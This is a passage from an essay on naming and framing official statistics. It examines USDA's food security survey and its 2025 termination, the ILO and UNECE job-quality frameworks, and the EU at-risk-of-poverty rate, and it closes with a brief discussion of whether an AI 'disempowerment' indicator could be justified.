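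The panel had already addressed much of this objection. It didn't deny that many of these people were hungry, and it asked the government to count hunger properly. But USDA thought such a count would need more detail about each person than the Current Population Survey could collect. Campaigners therefore lost the official use of the word "hunger" without gaining a new figure. After the change, a USDA Economic Research Service web page stated that the department "does not have a measure of hunger".

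*NAS releases report on food security and hunger measurement* (2006), a post on the blog *U.S. Food Policy*, anticipated this on the day the panel reported. It warned that if the government stopped counting the hungry for several years, anti-hunger advocates would be disappointed and a fairly expensive survey could lose one of its main constituencies. The same groups kept using the figures, however, and have campaigned since 2025 to bring the survey back.

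The campaigners' case about the ordinary meaning of "hunger" was stronger than the panel allowed. *Improving Communication of Food Security Statistics* (USDA Economic Research Service, 2010) describes a survey that asked likely voters which conditions the government should call hunger. Nearly 46 per cent thought that being unable to afford nutritious meals was, or might be, hunger. Almost 17 per cent were unsure whether the word applied even to people who had gone short of food on several days, felt weak and dizzy, fallen ill and lost weight. The median answer was close to USDA's usage before 2006. But opinions varied so widely that readers could have taken "hunger" in a headline to mean very different things, and the agency took that as a reason to keep the new labels.

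Journalists kept using the old word. In 2009 CNN's business site reported that the number of Americans who "were hungry" had risen to 14.6 per cent, when 14.6 per cent of households had been food insecure at some time in the previous year. A *Washington Post* column made the opposite error, implying that a single answer about worry made a household food insecure, although a USDA author had told the columnist the day before that it took three. When the budget office authorised further collection of the survey in December 2009, it asked USDA to list the most common misreadings and explain how it would prevent them. USDA replied that misreadings seemed to be getting rarer, possibly because of its efforts, and that some were unavoidable because "some parties distort the meaning".

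The new category did give people who disagreed about welfare a common number. In *Reducing Hunger and Very Low Food Security*, congressional testimony from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Rector (2016) blames much of the problem on how poor households spend their money, including on cigarettes and fast food, but accepts very low food security as a useful, rough approximation of hunger. The broader category of food insecurity was more contentious. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2014) ridiculed figures that showed Americans as more food insecure than families in Angola, though it acknowledged that the two countries' figures used different standards.

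### The end of the survey

On 20 September 2025, USDA (2025) announced that it would end the household food security reports, calling them "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous". It said that the Clinton administration had created the study to support expanding food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), and that the study had produced only "subjective, liberal fodder". It also said that food insecurity had remained "virtually unchanged" although SNAP spending rose by more than 87 per cent between 2019 and 2023. The press contact was at the Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, not at the statistical agency that produced the figures.

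The statement's history omits the 1990 Act that President Bush signed, and its account of the trend is wrong. Food insecurity fell from 10.5 per cent in 2019 to 10.2 per cent in 2021, then rose to 13.5 per cent in 2023. Rachidi and Gundersen (2026), in *The End of the Food Security Supplement in the Current Population Survey*, attribute the rise after 2021 to inflation. Even a steady rate would have proved little about food stamps, since the panel had warned in 2006 that the national rate could not show whether food programmes worked, because many other things affect it.

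The statement doesn't mention the labels, but a defence of the decision published three days later does. *Why the USDA Is Justified in Ending the Food Security Survey* (2025), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argued that the press and politicians still treated food insecurity as hunger, 19 years after the panel had told them not to. Its examples included a *Wall Street Journal* headline about the end of the "Annual Hunger Survey". It also objected that words such as "worried" and "balanced" are subjective, and that a quarter of food-insecure households had incomes in the top three fifths.

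Rachidi and Gundersen, writing for the same institute ten months later, call USDA's own report "accurate and careful" and blame its users. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, once said that one in five American children lives in poverty and "goes to sleep hungry at night". In 2024, 19.5 per cent of children lived in food-insecure households, but the parents of only 5.9 per cent reported any sign that a child had eaten less during the year. "Politicized" is thus a fair description of how some people used the figures, which USDA did not control, but not of the report itself.

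The timing made the decision look worse. In July 2025 President Trump had signed a law that shifted SNAP costs to the states and extended work requirements. Douglas (2026), in *Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder*, reported for Reuters that a year later 4.7 million people, about 11 per cent of participants, had lost their benefits. CLASP (2025), an anti-poverty group, accused USDA of ensuring that the damage would be "harder to measure and easier to ignore". The timing fits that charge but can't prove it. The survey's results had even been favourable to Trump's first administration, since food insecurity did not rise in 2020 despite the pandemic. But people would have used the next few years of figures as evidence in a dispute about the cuts, whatever the agency called its categories.

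Rabbitt and colleagues' report, the last in the series, came out in December 2025, months later than usual. It estimated that 13.7 per cent of households (18.3 million) were food insecure in 2024, which was not significantly different from 2023, and that 5.4 per cent (7.2 million) had very low food security. The series has no figure for 2025 because the Census Bureau did not run the supplement that December.

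### Whether other data are enough

USDA said it had "more timely and accurate data sets", and AEI counted eleven other government surveys with questions about food insecurity. Rachidi and Gundersen respond that none of them can replace the supplement. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same families for decades, did not include these questions between 2004 and 2014. Answers to individual questions in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey are withheld to protect confidentiality. Neither survey is large enough to estimate rates for individual states. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey has one question about food, and CSIS puts its response rate at 1 to 10 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the USDA survey in 2023.

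An example AEI gives in support of the alternative surveys also shows their main weakness. The National Health Interview Survey found that 5.9 per cent of adults lived with food insecurity in 2021, while USDA's figure for that year was 10.2 per cent of households. Both figures may be sound, but the surveys count different things, so one series cannot be used to continue the other. The other surveys would probably reveal a large national increase, but they are much less likely to reveal a small one, or one confined to Ohio. Matthew Rabbitt, who led the last three reports, told Reuters that there is no longer any comparable information on children.

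Ending the survey also removed data that a government could use to check exaggerated claims about hunger. Rachidi and Gundersen describe studies of "college hunger", several of which reported that more than half of students were food insecure. The studies drew wide press coverage, and California and New Jersey passed laws on the subject. Many of the samples were unrepresentative, and few students had responded. The Current Population Survey put the rate for full-time students aged 18 to 25 at between 9.1 and 9.9 per cent from 2014 to 2018, well below the rate for others their age.

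Rachidi and Gundersen recommend that USDA restore the survey but report only very low food security. This would drop the category that critics attack most often, but it would also leave out households that keep everyone fed by giving up variety and quality.

### Attempts to restore it

Maine had used the USDA figures to track its progress towards ending hunger by 2030. In March 2026 its legislature passed the country's first law requiring an annual state survey of food insecurity. The governor's office expects the first report by early 2027. Maine will be able to track its own progress with the surveys, but without a national survey it can't compare itself with the national average.

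Democrats in Congress have introduced bills to restore the national survey. Wesley Bell and Nanette Barragán introduced the *Food Assurance and Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House on 21 November 2025. It would write the survey questions into law and require an annual public report. In May 2026 a member filed an amendment containing the same questions with the House Rules Committee (2026). On 24 June, Lisa Blunt Rochester and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate bill of the same name (U.S. Congress, 2026), which went to committee.

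None of this had brought the survey back by late 2026. The report on 2025 would normally have come out that September. That month, Bread for the World's *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026) noted that the gap in the data had begun. On 30 November, Malveaux's newspaper column *Gratitude Is Not a Food Policy* (2026) still treated the survey as ended.

### What a legal duty could have done

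The Food Research & Action Center's *Federal Food Security Data Collection* (2026), a campaign briefing, argues that the most effective way to protect the survey is to put it into federal law. The 1990 Act didn't do this. It called for a method of measurement and a ten-year plan for monitoring nutrition, and USDA continued the annual reports long after the ten years had passed. In its September statement the department promised to "prioritize statutory requirements", which suggests its officials didn't think any law required the reports. The general US rules on statistics would have given the survey little protection, since they require agencies to be relevant and objective but don't list what they must publish.

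If the House bill had been law in 2025, the administration could not lawfully have ended the survey with a press release. It would have had to persuade Congress to repeal the duty or openly break the law. The bill also blocks some less obvious ways to weaken the survey. It fixes the questions for 2026 to 2028, so USDA could not keep the survey's name and drop the questions about skipped meals, and it provides money to pay the Census Bureau. But it sets no deadline for the annual report, so an administration could still publish it after an election, as one did in 2006.

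The protection would delay scientific improvements to the measure. The panel wanted USDA to revise the wording and order of the questions, but under the bill that would have to wait until after 2028. Later changes would need testing, public comment and clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, whose staff had criticised the measure in 2003.

A law is also hardest to pass once people are fighting over the figures. The bills must pass a Congress that has just cut food stamps. They then need either the signature of the president who ended the survey or enough votes to override his veto. In 1990, when both parties supported food monitoring, a law requiring annual publication would probably have been much easier to pass.

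## From "decent work" to "quality of employment"

In the food security case, one agency changed a label and kept its measure. For statistics on working conditions, international organisations instead built two frameworks side by side. "Decent work" is the framework of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and trade unions are all represented. "Quality of employment" comes from statisticians working through the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), who wanted a framework that did not judge any country's labour market. The two share many indicators, and the ILO helped to develop both.

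### How decent work became a set of indicators

Juan Somavía, then the ILO's director-general, introduced the idea of decent work in 1999, describing it as the chance for women and men to find productive work "in conditions of freedom, equity, security and human dignity". Three years later, *Measuring Decent Work with Statistical Indicators* (Anker, Chernyshev and colleagues, 2002), an ILO paper, acknowledged that there were still no agreed indicators and proposed a first set. To explain why they were needed, the foreword quotes Somavía's argument that the ILO could not promote decent work effectively unless it could measure "progress and deficits". The ILO is entitled to advocate decent work because that is its declared objective, but a national statistical office has no such objective and may worry that readers will assume it does.

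The first attempts at measurement went badly. In 2003 the ILO's own journal published several competing methods. One of them gave Russia a smaller "decent work deficit" than Britain, the United States or Japan, and placed Spain and Italy behind Tanzania and Nepal, according to *The Quality of Employment and Decent Work*, an academic article based partly on interviews with about 50 labour market experts. The article attributes these results to a lack of comparable data. Employers, and to some extent governments, objected to being ranked, and the work stalled. The International Organisation of Employers complained in 2008 that the concept had no clear parameters and ignored differences between labour markets. Many gender experts also disliked a single national score, because it would hide the gap between men's and women's jobs.

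Having a goal in the name probably made all this harder, since a low score for decent work implies that a country's jobs are indecent. It also made the definition difficult to revise. The article argues that the ILO wrote the definition as a mission statement, so nobody knew which parts were fixed values and which were open to research. For example, social dialogue, meaning negotiation between employers, workers and governments, may be a cause of decent work rather than part of it. But anyone who proposed removing it from the definition would have seemed to be attacking trade unions.

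Still, the recorded complaints are about rankings and vagueness, and none comes from a statistical office that considered the word "decent" improper. In *Reporting regularly on decent work in the world*, Anker and Annycke (2009) mention a "supposed concern" among employers that the evidence might call national policies into question, and dismiss it as needless. They also blame the ILO's reluctance to pay for indicators and government labour statisticians' habit of concentrating on employment and unemployment.

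At a meeting in September 2008, experts from governments, employers and unions agreed on a framework. It has no overall score. The ILO's *Decent Work Indicators* (2012), a manual for statisticians, sets out the framework's ten elements: job opportunities, pay, hours, family life, work that should be abolished, job stability, equal treatment, safety, social security and social dialogue. The main indicators include the unemployment rate, the share of workers on low pay, fatal injuries and trade union membership. The framework also includes descriptions of national law on 21 topics, such as the minimum wage and the right to organise.

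The ILO took the framework to the International Conference of Labour Statisticians later that year. The ILO's *Report of the International Labour Organization on labour statistics* (2008) records that delegates adopted full statistical standards on child labour and working time, but only offered guidance for further development on decent work. They standardised topics with a definition they could agree on. They were evidently not avoiding moral subjects, since child labour is as morally charged as any subject in labour statistics.

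### A framework without verdicts

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the ILO's statisticians presented a joint paper, *Measurement of the quality of employment*, in February 2000, months after Somavía's speech. International organisations were then working from different values. Statistics Korea's *고용의 질 측정방법 연구*, a study of ways to measure job quality, traces the ILO's concept to workers' rights, the OECD's to growth and competition, and the EU's to growth combined with social cohesion. After several rounds of talks, the organisations set up a joint task force to find a common set of indicators. They wanted to reframe the concept neutrally, as a descriptive one that organisations with different values could all use.

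Statistics Canada chaired the task force. In June 2010 the Conference of European Statisticians endorsed the task force's list of potential indicators, but asked for more national trials, precise definitions and guidance on interpretation. In 2012 the Conference mandated an expert group, chaired by Germany, to revise the concept, settle the indicators and define them. The mandate bound only the group, so no country had to publish anything. The Conference endorsed the group's 320-page *Handbook on measuring quality of employment* (2015) three years later.

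The European Commission's *UNECE indicators on quality of employment* explains that the aim was to measure the relevant aspects without a link to any policy agenda, "leaving the evaluation to policy makers or researchers". The framework therefore does not classify any value of an indicator as high or low quality. The Commission presents this as following the UN's Fundamental Principles, although they require impartial methods and do not forbid benchmarks.

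In this framework, quality of employment covers everything about a job that may affect the worker's well-being. The framework has seven dimensions. The examples below come from a draft list of about 50 indicators that Körner (2013), of Germany's Federal Statistical Office, attached to his paper *Measuring quality of employment*.

| Dimension | Example from the draft list |
|---|---|
| Safety and ethics of employment | Fatal injuries per 100,000 employed people |
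| Income and benefits | Share of employees on low pay |
| Working time and work-life balance | Share of people who usually work 49 hours or more a week |
| Security of employment and social protection | Share of employees aged 25 and over on fixed-term contracts |
| Social dialogue | Share of employees covered by collective wage bargaining |
| Skills development and training | Share of people with more education than their occupation normally requires |
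| Relationships at work and motivation | Share of people who can choose the order of their tasks or their methods |

Some differences from decent work are only in the wording. The ILO counts people who work more than 48 hours a week under "excessive hours", while Körner's list counts people who work 49 hours or more. These are the same people if hours are recorded as whole numbers. The ILO puts child labour and forced labour under "work that should be abolished", while UNECE puts them under "safety and ethics".

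The concept also became narrower as it became more neutral. Quality of employment covers only people who have a job, so it leaves out the unemployment rate, a main indicator of decent work. If a recession destroys mostly bad jobs, average quality can rise because the people who held those jobs are no longer in the figures. The draft list also leaves out descriptions of national law.

### Indicators with no agreed good direction

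Körner calls the main difficulty the "problem of normativity". Statisticians have to provide relevant information, but professional ethics require them to leave value judgements to users. He thinks selecting indicators is fairly straightforward, but their "polarity", meaning whether an increase is good or bad, causes more trouble. Fixing a polarity for each indicator would amount to publishing an official list of good and bad jobs.

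The expert group responded by writing a sheet for every indicator, with a definition, recommended data sources and advice on interpretation. Körner illustrates this with the 49-hour indicator. Long hours can reasonably be treated as harmful, because an ILO convention of 1919 set a limit of 48 hours a week and later research links long hours to poorer health and more injuries. But managers and the self-employed tend to work longer than average, and people who control their own time experience long hours differently, so users should check who is working the hours before calling an increase in long hours bad.

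Job tenure, the time a person has spent with their current employer, is less obviously better when it is longer. Suppose 40 of a factory's 100 workers have been there for at least ten years, and a year later the share has risen to 50 per cent. Different events could produce the same figure. Perhaps nobody left and ten more people reached ten years. The factory may instead have laid off 20 of its newer workers, leaving 40 long-serving workers out of 80. Or the ten people who reached ten years may have wanted better jobs elsewhere but found that nobody was hiring.

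Something like the second case happened across the EU. *Job stability in Europe over the cycle* (Bachmann and Felder, 2018) found that average tenure rose slightly between 2002 and 2012 because employers had laid off a disproportionate number of recent recruits during the economic crisis. A minister could truthfully have announced that Europeans were staying in their jobs for longer, even though the underlying trend was downward after adjusting for changes in the make-up of the workforce.

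Workers may feel less secure at such a time even if average tenure holds up. Eurofound (2015), an EU agency that studies working conditions, explains that people's sense of security depends on the risk of dismissal, their chances of finding another job, and the benefits they would get in the meantime. The draft list therefore includes a question on whether people think they might lose their job in the next six months. A user can usually tell the three cases apart by looking at average tenure together with the share who say yes and the number of people in work.

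The draft list's indicator for part-time work counts only people who work few hours involuntarily. Part-time work as a whole can rise because more parents get the shorter hours they wanted or because managers cut shop assistants' hours, but a rise in involuntary part-time work is nearly always bad. The definition relies on workers' own view of whether they had a choice. A mother who can't find childcare may report that she chose to work part-time, and a user would need the separate indicator on access to childcare to notice the problem.

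Körner concedes that more than 50 indicators are probably too many for most users, and that many ask for something shorter. A single index would need weights for the seven dimensions, which the framework deliberately doesn't provide, although he suggests that users could choose their own. He also points out that anyone who writes a press release has to pick a few indicators anyway. A statistician who does this makes some of the judgements that the framework was supposed to leave to others.

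### Which framework offices used

Quality of employment has done better in Europe than decent work. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the quality of employment indicators on its website in 2011, and Eurostat has a database covering the EU, Britain and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. By about 2013 the ILO had produced roughly 17 country profiles of decent work, but each used whatever data the country had, so the profiles were not comparable. *The Quality of Employment and Decent Work* also reports that academics used the term "decent work" less than any of the related terms included in its search.

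The neutral name may have had little to do with this. Eurostat fills its database from five sources, including the EU's labour force survey and its statistics on accidents at work, which would exist without the framework. The ILO had to persuade governments around the world, many with far less money for statistics, to standardise their surveys. The article attributes Europe's lead to comparable data, political will and researchers independent of employers, unions and governments. European officials did not avoid the normative term either, since the EU paid for the ILO's manual and for a project that helped countries monitor decent work.

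Other indicators in the article suggest that the name matters even less. In 2001 EU governments agreed on indicators of "quality of work", a fairly bland title. The Commission had proposed ten broad dimensions, but political negotiation cut so much that the final list left out wages. The ILO succeeded with another of its concepts, the "informal sector", after it provided a clear definition and standard questionnaires. The most successful example is the UN's Human Development Index, whose name is almost as approving as "decent work".

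The neutral framework was also no quicker to produce. The ILO took nine years to get from a speech to an agreed set of indicators, and the quality of employment group took fifteen to get from its first joint paper to a handbook. The OECD was a member of the expert group but still built its own framework, which has three dimensions, according to *Measuring and assessing job quality* (2017).

"Decent work" later gained political backing that "quality of employment" never had. Anker and colleagues had complained in 2002 that only two of the 48 indicators for the UN's Millennium Development Goals dealt directly with work. In 2015 the UN General Assembly included "decent work for all" in the eighth of the Sustainable Development Goals that replaced them. Countries now report unemployment, child labour and workplace injuries under that goal. Specialists still use UNECE's term, for example in the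 *Handbook on Forms of Employment* (2022), which builds on an international classification that sorts workers partly by their authority over their work.

The neutral framework was used more in Europe, but the evidence doesn't show how much of this was due to its framing rather than to money, existing surveys and political backing. A fair test would give offices with similar data and budgets the same indicators under different names, and nobody has run one.

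### Whether such a framework can be value-free

Critics can object that the experts had made their most important value judgements before they wrote any advice about polarity. "Quality" and "well-being" are terms of approval. The framework is written from the worker's point of view, and Körner acknowledges that an employer's view, or society's, might differ. Listing fixed-term contracts under "security of employment" implies that an increase is bad, whatever is written on the indicator sheet.

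Informal employment shows how much the selection can matter. Körner's draft still marked it "experimental", although it is the normal kind of work in many poorer countries. The expert group included WIEGO, a network concerned with women in informal employment, and Carre, Negrete and Vanek (2016) later wrote a brief for WIEGO on how informal employment relates to the framework's other indicators. A group with more members from Africa and South Asia might have put informal employment at the centre of the framework from the start.

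The Commission argues in its defence that the experts chose indicators that research had already shown to be relevant to well-being. But researchers can't show that an indicator is relevant to well-being without deciding what well-being is. If they measure it by job satisfaction, bad jobs can look acceptable, because people in poor conditions tend to lower their expectations. If they measure it by health, they may get a different list of indicators.

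In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls findings of this kind "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which at least one variable is defined using a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can test this with data only after deciding what counts as doing well. Körner's draft list includes average commuting time, and the case for including it rests on a mixed claim.

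UNECE's rationale resembles a proposal by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, which Alexandrova rejects. Nagel wanted scientists to estimate how far something meets a given standard and to leave approval of the standard to others. A scientist could report that *if* well-being means life satisfaction, commuting reduces it. Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose the standard, and that researchers make further value judgements whenever they decide what to ask, whom to ask and when. They also learn about values from their data. Psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what happens to children in orphanages. If they handed every such decision to philosophers or politicians, that knowledge would go unused.

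She warns that scientists may impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject, and that they may fail to notice their own values. She asks researchers to state the value judgements behind a measure, then check whether the finding holds under the main rival definitions. If it does, the disagreement about values doesn't matter for that finding. If it doesn't, they should put the choice of definition to a public discussion that includes the scientists, the officials who will use the figures and a representative sample of the people affected. On her view, a measure that contains values is objective if it has survived open scrutiny.

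Alexandrova's example is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office published its proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public whether the list was complete and well balanced. The final version combined people's own reports of happiness and life satisfaction with facts such as life expectancy. The example is not strong enough to support her theory. The office collected answers through an online questionnaire, so people with strong views were presumably more likely to reply, and it settled disputes largely by including as many measures as it could. Alexandrova grants that the measure has problems and that proper deliberation would be expensive, with uncertain results.

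Judged by her rules, the two labour frameworks have opposite strengths. UNECE's is strong on disclosure, because its indicator sheets give the reason for including each indicator and describe when it can mislead. But the expert group's listed members were countries, international bodies and WIEGO, with no employers' federation or trade union. The ILO's concept is more openly normative, but its framework came out of a more inclusive process, a meeting where employers and unions took part.

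Her rules would also allow a statistical office to call its measure "disempowerment". The office would have to state which losses of influence it considers bad, test whether the trend holds under other definitions, and consult the people whose decisions are at stake. This would answer philosophical doubts about whether the figure could be objective, but a minister who disliked the result could still call it politicised, as the US Department of Agriculture did with its own food security reports.

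## The European "at risk of poverty" rate: an official indicator named after a risk

Eurostat has published an indicator named after a risk, the "at risk of poverty" rate, for more than twenty years. This precedent helps answer an objection that a statistician could make to an indicator of disempowerment without objecting to its values. The proposed indicator comes from a worry about something that may never happen, and official statistics mostly describe what has already happened.

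Eurostat's glossary entry *At-risk-of-poverty rate* (2025) defines the rate as the share of people whose equivalised disposable income is below 60 per cent of the national median. Disposable income is what a household has to spend after taxes, including any pensions and benefits. Statisticians "equivalise" it by adjusting for household size, since a household of four needs more money than one person but less than four times as much. *Poverty and social exclusion in the EU after Laeken-part 1* (Dennis and Guio, 2003) gives the scale: the first adult counts as 1, anyone else aged 14 or over as 0.5, and each younger child as 0.3.

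A couple with two young children therefore has an equivalent size of 2.1. If the family has €42,000 a year, each member counts as having €20,000. In a country where the median is €30,000, the threshold is €18,000, so none of them is at risk of poverty. If the family had €37,000, all four would be.

The calculation includes no probability or forecast, and for most households it uses income from the year before the survey. The 2025 survey found that 72.4 million people, or 16.3 per cent of the EU's population, were at risk of poverty based on their 2024 incomes, according to Kurzy.cz's *At-risk-of-poverty rate in the EU remains broadly stable*, a repost of a Eurostat article.

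### From "low income" to "at risk of poverty"

The indicator first had a blander name, the "low income rate after transfers". In March 2001 the EU's heads of government asked for a common set of indicators of social inclusion by the end of the year, to monitor progress towards their goal of a "decisive impact" on poverty by 2010. The Social Protection Committee, through which governments coordinate social policy, reported that October. Eurostat's *The open method of coordination to monitor social inclusion policies* reproduces the committee's report, which lists the low income rate first and includes related indicators of the persistence of low income and the "low income gap". EU leaders endorsed the set of 18 at Laeken, in Belgium, in December.

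By the time Dennis and Guio presented the results for Eurostat, the low income rate had been renamed the at-risk-of-poverty rate, and the other income indicators had been renamed to match. The line stayed at 60 per cent of the median. The new name replaced a technical term with one that contains the word "poverty", whereas the US Department of Agriculture replaced "hunger" with a more technical term.

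The European Commission's statistical report *Income, poverty and social exclusion* (2002) says it refers to the risk of income poverty "to underline the relative aspect", because what counts as an adequate living standard differs between societies and changes over time. This explanation is slightly odd, since "risk" doesn't suggest a comparison with one's neighbours. Governments may also have found it more comfortable to announce that people were at risk of poverty than that they were poor.

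The same report contains a better justification for the word "risk". Studies in several industrialised countries had found that many people on low incomes were not deprived, while some people above the line were. A family can get through one bad year on savings or help from relatives, but getting through several is much harder. In the report's figures for Belgium, 6 per cent of people who were never below the line between 1994 and 1997 lacked three or more basic items, such as adequate clothing or a yearly holiday. The share was 11 per cent for those below it once, 22 per cent for those below it twice, and 48 per cent for those below it in at least three of the four years. Low income makes deprivation more likely but does not prove it, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by a risk.

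### The wider indicator and the EU's targets

Eurostat also publishes the share of people "at risk of poverty or social exclusion". This wider indicator covers people at risk of poverty, people who cannot afford a number of ordinary goods and activities ("severe material and social deprivation"), and people in households where working-age adults did little paid work during the year ("very low work intensity"). Each person counts once, even if they are in all three groups. The word "risk" fits this indicator less well, since a family that can't afford to heat its home is already deprived.

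Eurostat's *20.9% of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion* (2026) put the number of people at risk in 2025 at 92.7 million, down from 93.3 million in 2024. These were still the latest figures when The Brussels Times' *Poverty risk divides EU as outer regions face double the average* (2026) reported the regional results in October. The highest regional rate was 54.8 per cent, in French Guiana.

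*Defining and Measuring Poverty* (Jones, 2010), a note for the European Anti-Poverty Network, reports that in 2010 EU ministers used these three components to set a target of at least 20 million fewer people in poverty or social exclusion by 2020. The EU now uses the wider indicator to monitor its 2030 target, but the definition has changed. Eurostat revised the list of items that people may be unable to afford and extended the work-intensity component from ages 18–59 to 18–64. A government's progress towards the two targets is therefore not directly comparable.

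### What made the name acceptable

Heads of government had asked for the indicators, and officials from every member state had agreed on them, so Eurostat did not have to decide on its own authority that low income was a problem. In *Income Indicators for the EU's Social Inclusion Strategy*, Maquet-Engsted and Stanton (2009), the secretary and chair of the committee's indicators group, call this political endorsement the "specific strength" of the EU's indicators. A government that strongly disliked the new name could have objected through its representatives.

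The committee also openly wanted a value judgement. Its first principle was that an indicator should have "a clear and accepted normative interpretation", so everyone should agree which direction is good. The quality of employment framework deliberately leaves that judgement out. Eurostat publishes both sets of indicators in its database, under a statistical law that requires neutral methods.

Regulation (EC) No 1177/2003, adopted in June 2003 and since replaced by a 2019 regulation, set up the EU survey of income and living conditions. Eurostat was already using the name "at risk of poverty" before then, so the law can't explain why people accepted the name. But the law does protect the data. The US Department of Agriculture could end its food security survey with a press release, while EU governments have a legal duty to supply the poverty data even if they would rather not.

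Because the threshold is published, critics can recalculate the rate instead of rejecting it. Dennis and Guio describe the line at 60 per cent of the median as conventional, and they show how much the rate depends on it. In 1999, 15 per cent of people in the EU were below that line. The figure would have been 5 per cent with a line at 40 per cent of the median, 9 per cent at 50, and 23 per cent at 70. A politician who considers 60 per cent too generous can quote the figure for 50 per cent from the same survey.

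Eurostat notes in its glossary that the rate "does not measure wealth or poverty" and that a low income compared with other residents "does not necessarily imply a low standard of living". A retired couple with savings and their own house may live well on a small pension, but the rate can still count them as at risk because it ignores their savings and the rent they don't pay. It also misses homeless people and residents of institutions, because the household survey leaves them out. Maquet-Engsted and Stanton consider these people the most excluded of all.

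The disclaimer has not changed how people talk. Euronews (2025) repeated it in an article that also said "millions of Europeans live in poverty" and referred to life "on the breadline". Specialists are hardly stricter. Dennis and Guio write of "how poor the poor are", and Maquet-Engsted and Stanton call the rate the EU's headline poverty indicator. The disclaimer gives Eurostat an answer when someone accuses it of exaggerating, but it probably does less to help the public understand.

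A plainer name for the indicator was available throughout. Statistics Finland's *Low income*, a page of definitions, calls the same figure the "low income rate", gives "at-risk-of-poverty-rate" in brackets, and notes that Finland has no official poverty line.

### How the rate can fall when everyone gets poorer

A recession can lower the rate because the threshold moves with median income. Suppose a country has five inhabitants, each living alone, and prices don't change from one year to the next.

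| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest income | €11,000 | €10,000 |
| Second | €16,000 | €11,000 |
| Middle (the median) | €20,000 | €15,000 |
| Fourth | €26,000 | €20,000 |
| Highest | €40,000 | €30,000 |
| Threshold (60% of that year's median) | €12,000 | €9,000 |
| At-risk-of-poverty rate | 20% | 0% |
| Rate anchored in year 1 | 20% | 40% |

In year 1 the poorest person is below the threshold of €12,000, so the rate is one in five. Everyone then loses income. The median falls by a quarter, which lowers the threshold to €9,000. The poorest person now has €1,000 less than before but is above the threshold, so the rate is zero and a government with a poverty target could announce that it had met it.

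The last row shows the remedy, an anchored rate, which keeps the threshold of a past year and adjusts it only for inflation. With the threshold still at €12,000, two of the five people are below it in year 2, so the anchored rate doubles while the standard rate falls to zero. The committee included an anchored rate among its secondary indicators in 2001. Without it, a fall in the main rate during a recession would have no clear interpretation, which would break the committee's own first principle.

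The two rates also diverge in a boom. In 1999 Ireland's standard rate was 18 per cent, but only 10 per cent of its people were below the 1996 threshold adjusted for inflation. Incomes had risen quickly, including those of many people near the bottom, but the median had risen too. Maquet-Engsted and Stanton found the same pattern in countries whose economies grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 2004 and 2006. The anchored rate fell sharply in all of them except Luxembourg, while the standard rate fell only in Poland, Slovakia and Lithuania.

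Neither version can replace the other. Somebody has to choose the base year, and the older it gets, the less the threshold reflects current ideas of a decent life. A threshold from 1996 makes no allowance for the internet connection that a child now needs for homework.

### Whether it measures poverty or inequality

*The EU's poverty reduction efforts should not aim at the wrong target*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the at-risk-of-poverty rate measures income inequality rather than poverty, which the analysis defines as being too poor to meet basic needs. In some countries, severe material deprivation moved very differently from the at-risk rate. The five incomes above illustrate the objection. The highest was 3.6 times the lowest in year 1 and 3 times the lowest in year 2, so the rate fell as the gap narrowed, although nobody was better off.

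The rate measures only part of inequality, because it depends on how far people at the bottom are from the middle, not on how far the rich are from everyone else. If the highest income in year 1 doubled to €80,000, the gap between top and bottom would also double, but the median and the at-risk rate would stay the same. This is one reason the EU publishes separate indicators of inequality.

Maquet-Engsted and Stanton defend the relative measure with a definition that EU governments adopted in 1975. That definition counts people as poor if a lack of resources excludes them from the "minimum acceptable way of life" in their own country. They argue that governments of rich countries want everyone to share in the general prosperity, a more ambitious aim than keeping people alive. The Commission's 2002 report cites Adam Smith's similar idea that necessities include whatever custom makes it indecent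 for respectable people to go without.

This is a good defence of relative poverty as a concept, but it only partly defends the rate, because the 1975 definition requires low resources that lead to exclusion and the rate measures only the low resources. In the Commission's data for the 1990s, most people at risk of income poverty did not have several kinds of deprivation at once. Bruegel and Eurostat's glossary agree that the rate doesn't measure poverty, which puts both at odds with the politicians who included it in a poverty target. The wider indicator partly answers the objection by adding a direct measure of deprivation.

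### A present state and a forecast

The European case shows that official statistics can include a concept named after a risk. It shows this only for risks where the thing counted is a defined condition that a survey can establish, so that two statisticians who disagree completely about poverty will still put the same households below the line.

Gradual disempowerment is a thesis about the future, including the possibility that people lose control permanently. A statistical office's estimate of the probability of that outcome would be very different from Eurostat's short-range predictions. Eurostat's flash estimate, which uses 2025 incomes, is that the at-risk rate will be 16.4 per cent in the 2026 survey, an increase it describes as statistically non-significant. The survey results will show how close the estimate was, and Eurostat can improve its method if it was wrong. Nobody could check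 a forecast of a unique catastrophe in that way, or calculate its margin of error from earlier cases.

An indicator of how organisations use AI today could have "risk" in its name without making a forecast, but the name would need evidence to support it. Researchers can observe both low income and deprivation, so they could show that Belgians with persistently low incomes were more likely to go without basic things. Nobody has observed a society that lost control to AI, so there is no comparable evidence that a given level of automated decision-making makes such a loss more likely. Until there is, a statistical office could publish the level, but calling it a risk of disempowerment would assert a connection that its data can't support.

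## Measures of influence that official statistics already contain

Surveys can record whether people are currently able to make or change a decision, which requires no forecast. Labour statisticians have classified workers partly by their authority since 1993. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals added indicators of how much say people have in politics and in their own health care and sexual relations. Outside official statistics, researchers have built an index of women's influence in farming that openly uses the word "disempowered".

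### Authority at work

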